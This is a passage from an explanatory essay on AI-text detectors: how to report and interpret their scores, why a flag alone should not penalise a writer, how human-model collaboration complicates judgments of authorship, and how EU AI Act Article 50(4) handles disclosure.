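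Each result should come with a date, the detector version, and the versions of the models that wrote the test texts. A writer who contests a flag needs to know which detector version produced it. The most useful figure is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, measured on the kind of writing the institution handles.

No one should face a penalty because of a score alone. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* notes that Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, warns against treating its report as the only basis for action against a student. A flag is much more useful when combined with other evidence. It multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by TPR/FPR, which is 22 for a detector with a TPR of 22% and an FPR of 1%. If one essay in ten is machine-written, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 22:9, which is the 71% probability in the first example. If a teacher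 already thinks machine authorship is as likely as not because the student can't explain their own argument, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 22:1, a probability of about 96%.

The calculation holds only if the other evidence is independent of the score. A teacher who finds the prose suspiciously smooth may be reacting to the same features the detector measures. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the essay are better evidence, because they don't depend on its style.

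### When people and models write together

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* raises the more basic objection that asking where the wording came from is already an obsolete way to assess intellectual work done with language models. Two researchers could hand in identical texts. One might have let a model construct the argument and accepted it without scrutiny, while the other might have developed and tested the argument in a long dialogue with the model, then asked it to write up the result. Their intellectual contributions would be very different, but no detector could identify the difference from the text alone.

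Classifying each sentence separately would not help, because the sentences are identical too. Ideas from the dialogue may also be spread through the whole text. The objection would hold even for a detector that kept its full accuracy on every new model, so better training data can't resolve it.

Detectors score wording, which is a strong objection to using them to judge how much thinking a person did. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* recommends that writers instead document their process with successive drafts, records of sources and selected exchanges with the model. Such records are incomplete, and a student could ask a model to invent them, but they bear more directly on the student's thinking than a detector's score does.

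But many uses of detection don't depend on how much thinking a person did. A developer who filters training data cares about the wording, whoever had the ideas. A researcher who measures the spread of machine text can report how much of each document a detector flags, as Chakrabarty and colleagues do, without deciding who deserves credit. Plenty of text also seems to involve a lot of machine writing. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, 15% of the books had more than half of their windows flagged. The paper accepts that detection still has some uses, and it does not claim that close collaboration with a model has become the usual way to write.

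Lawmakers can also write rules that do not depend on judging from the wording whether AI wrote a text. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. It exempts text that a person has reviewed or had editorial control over, provided someone also holds editorial responsibility for it. A regulator can check whether the exemption applies by asking who reviewed the text and who is responsible for it, whichever model helped to write it.
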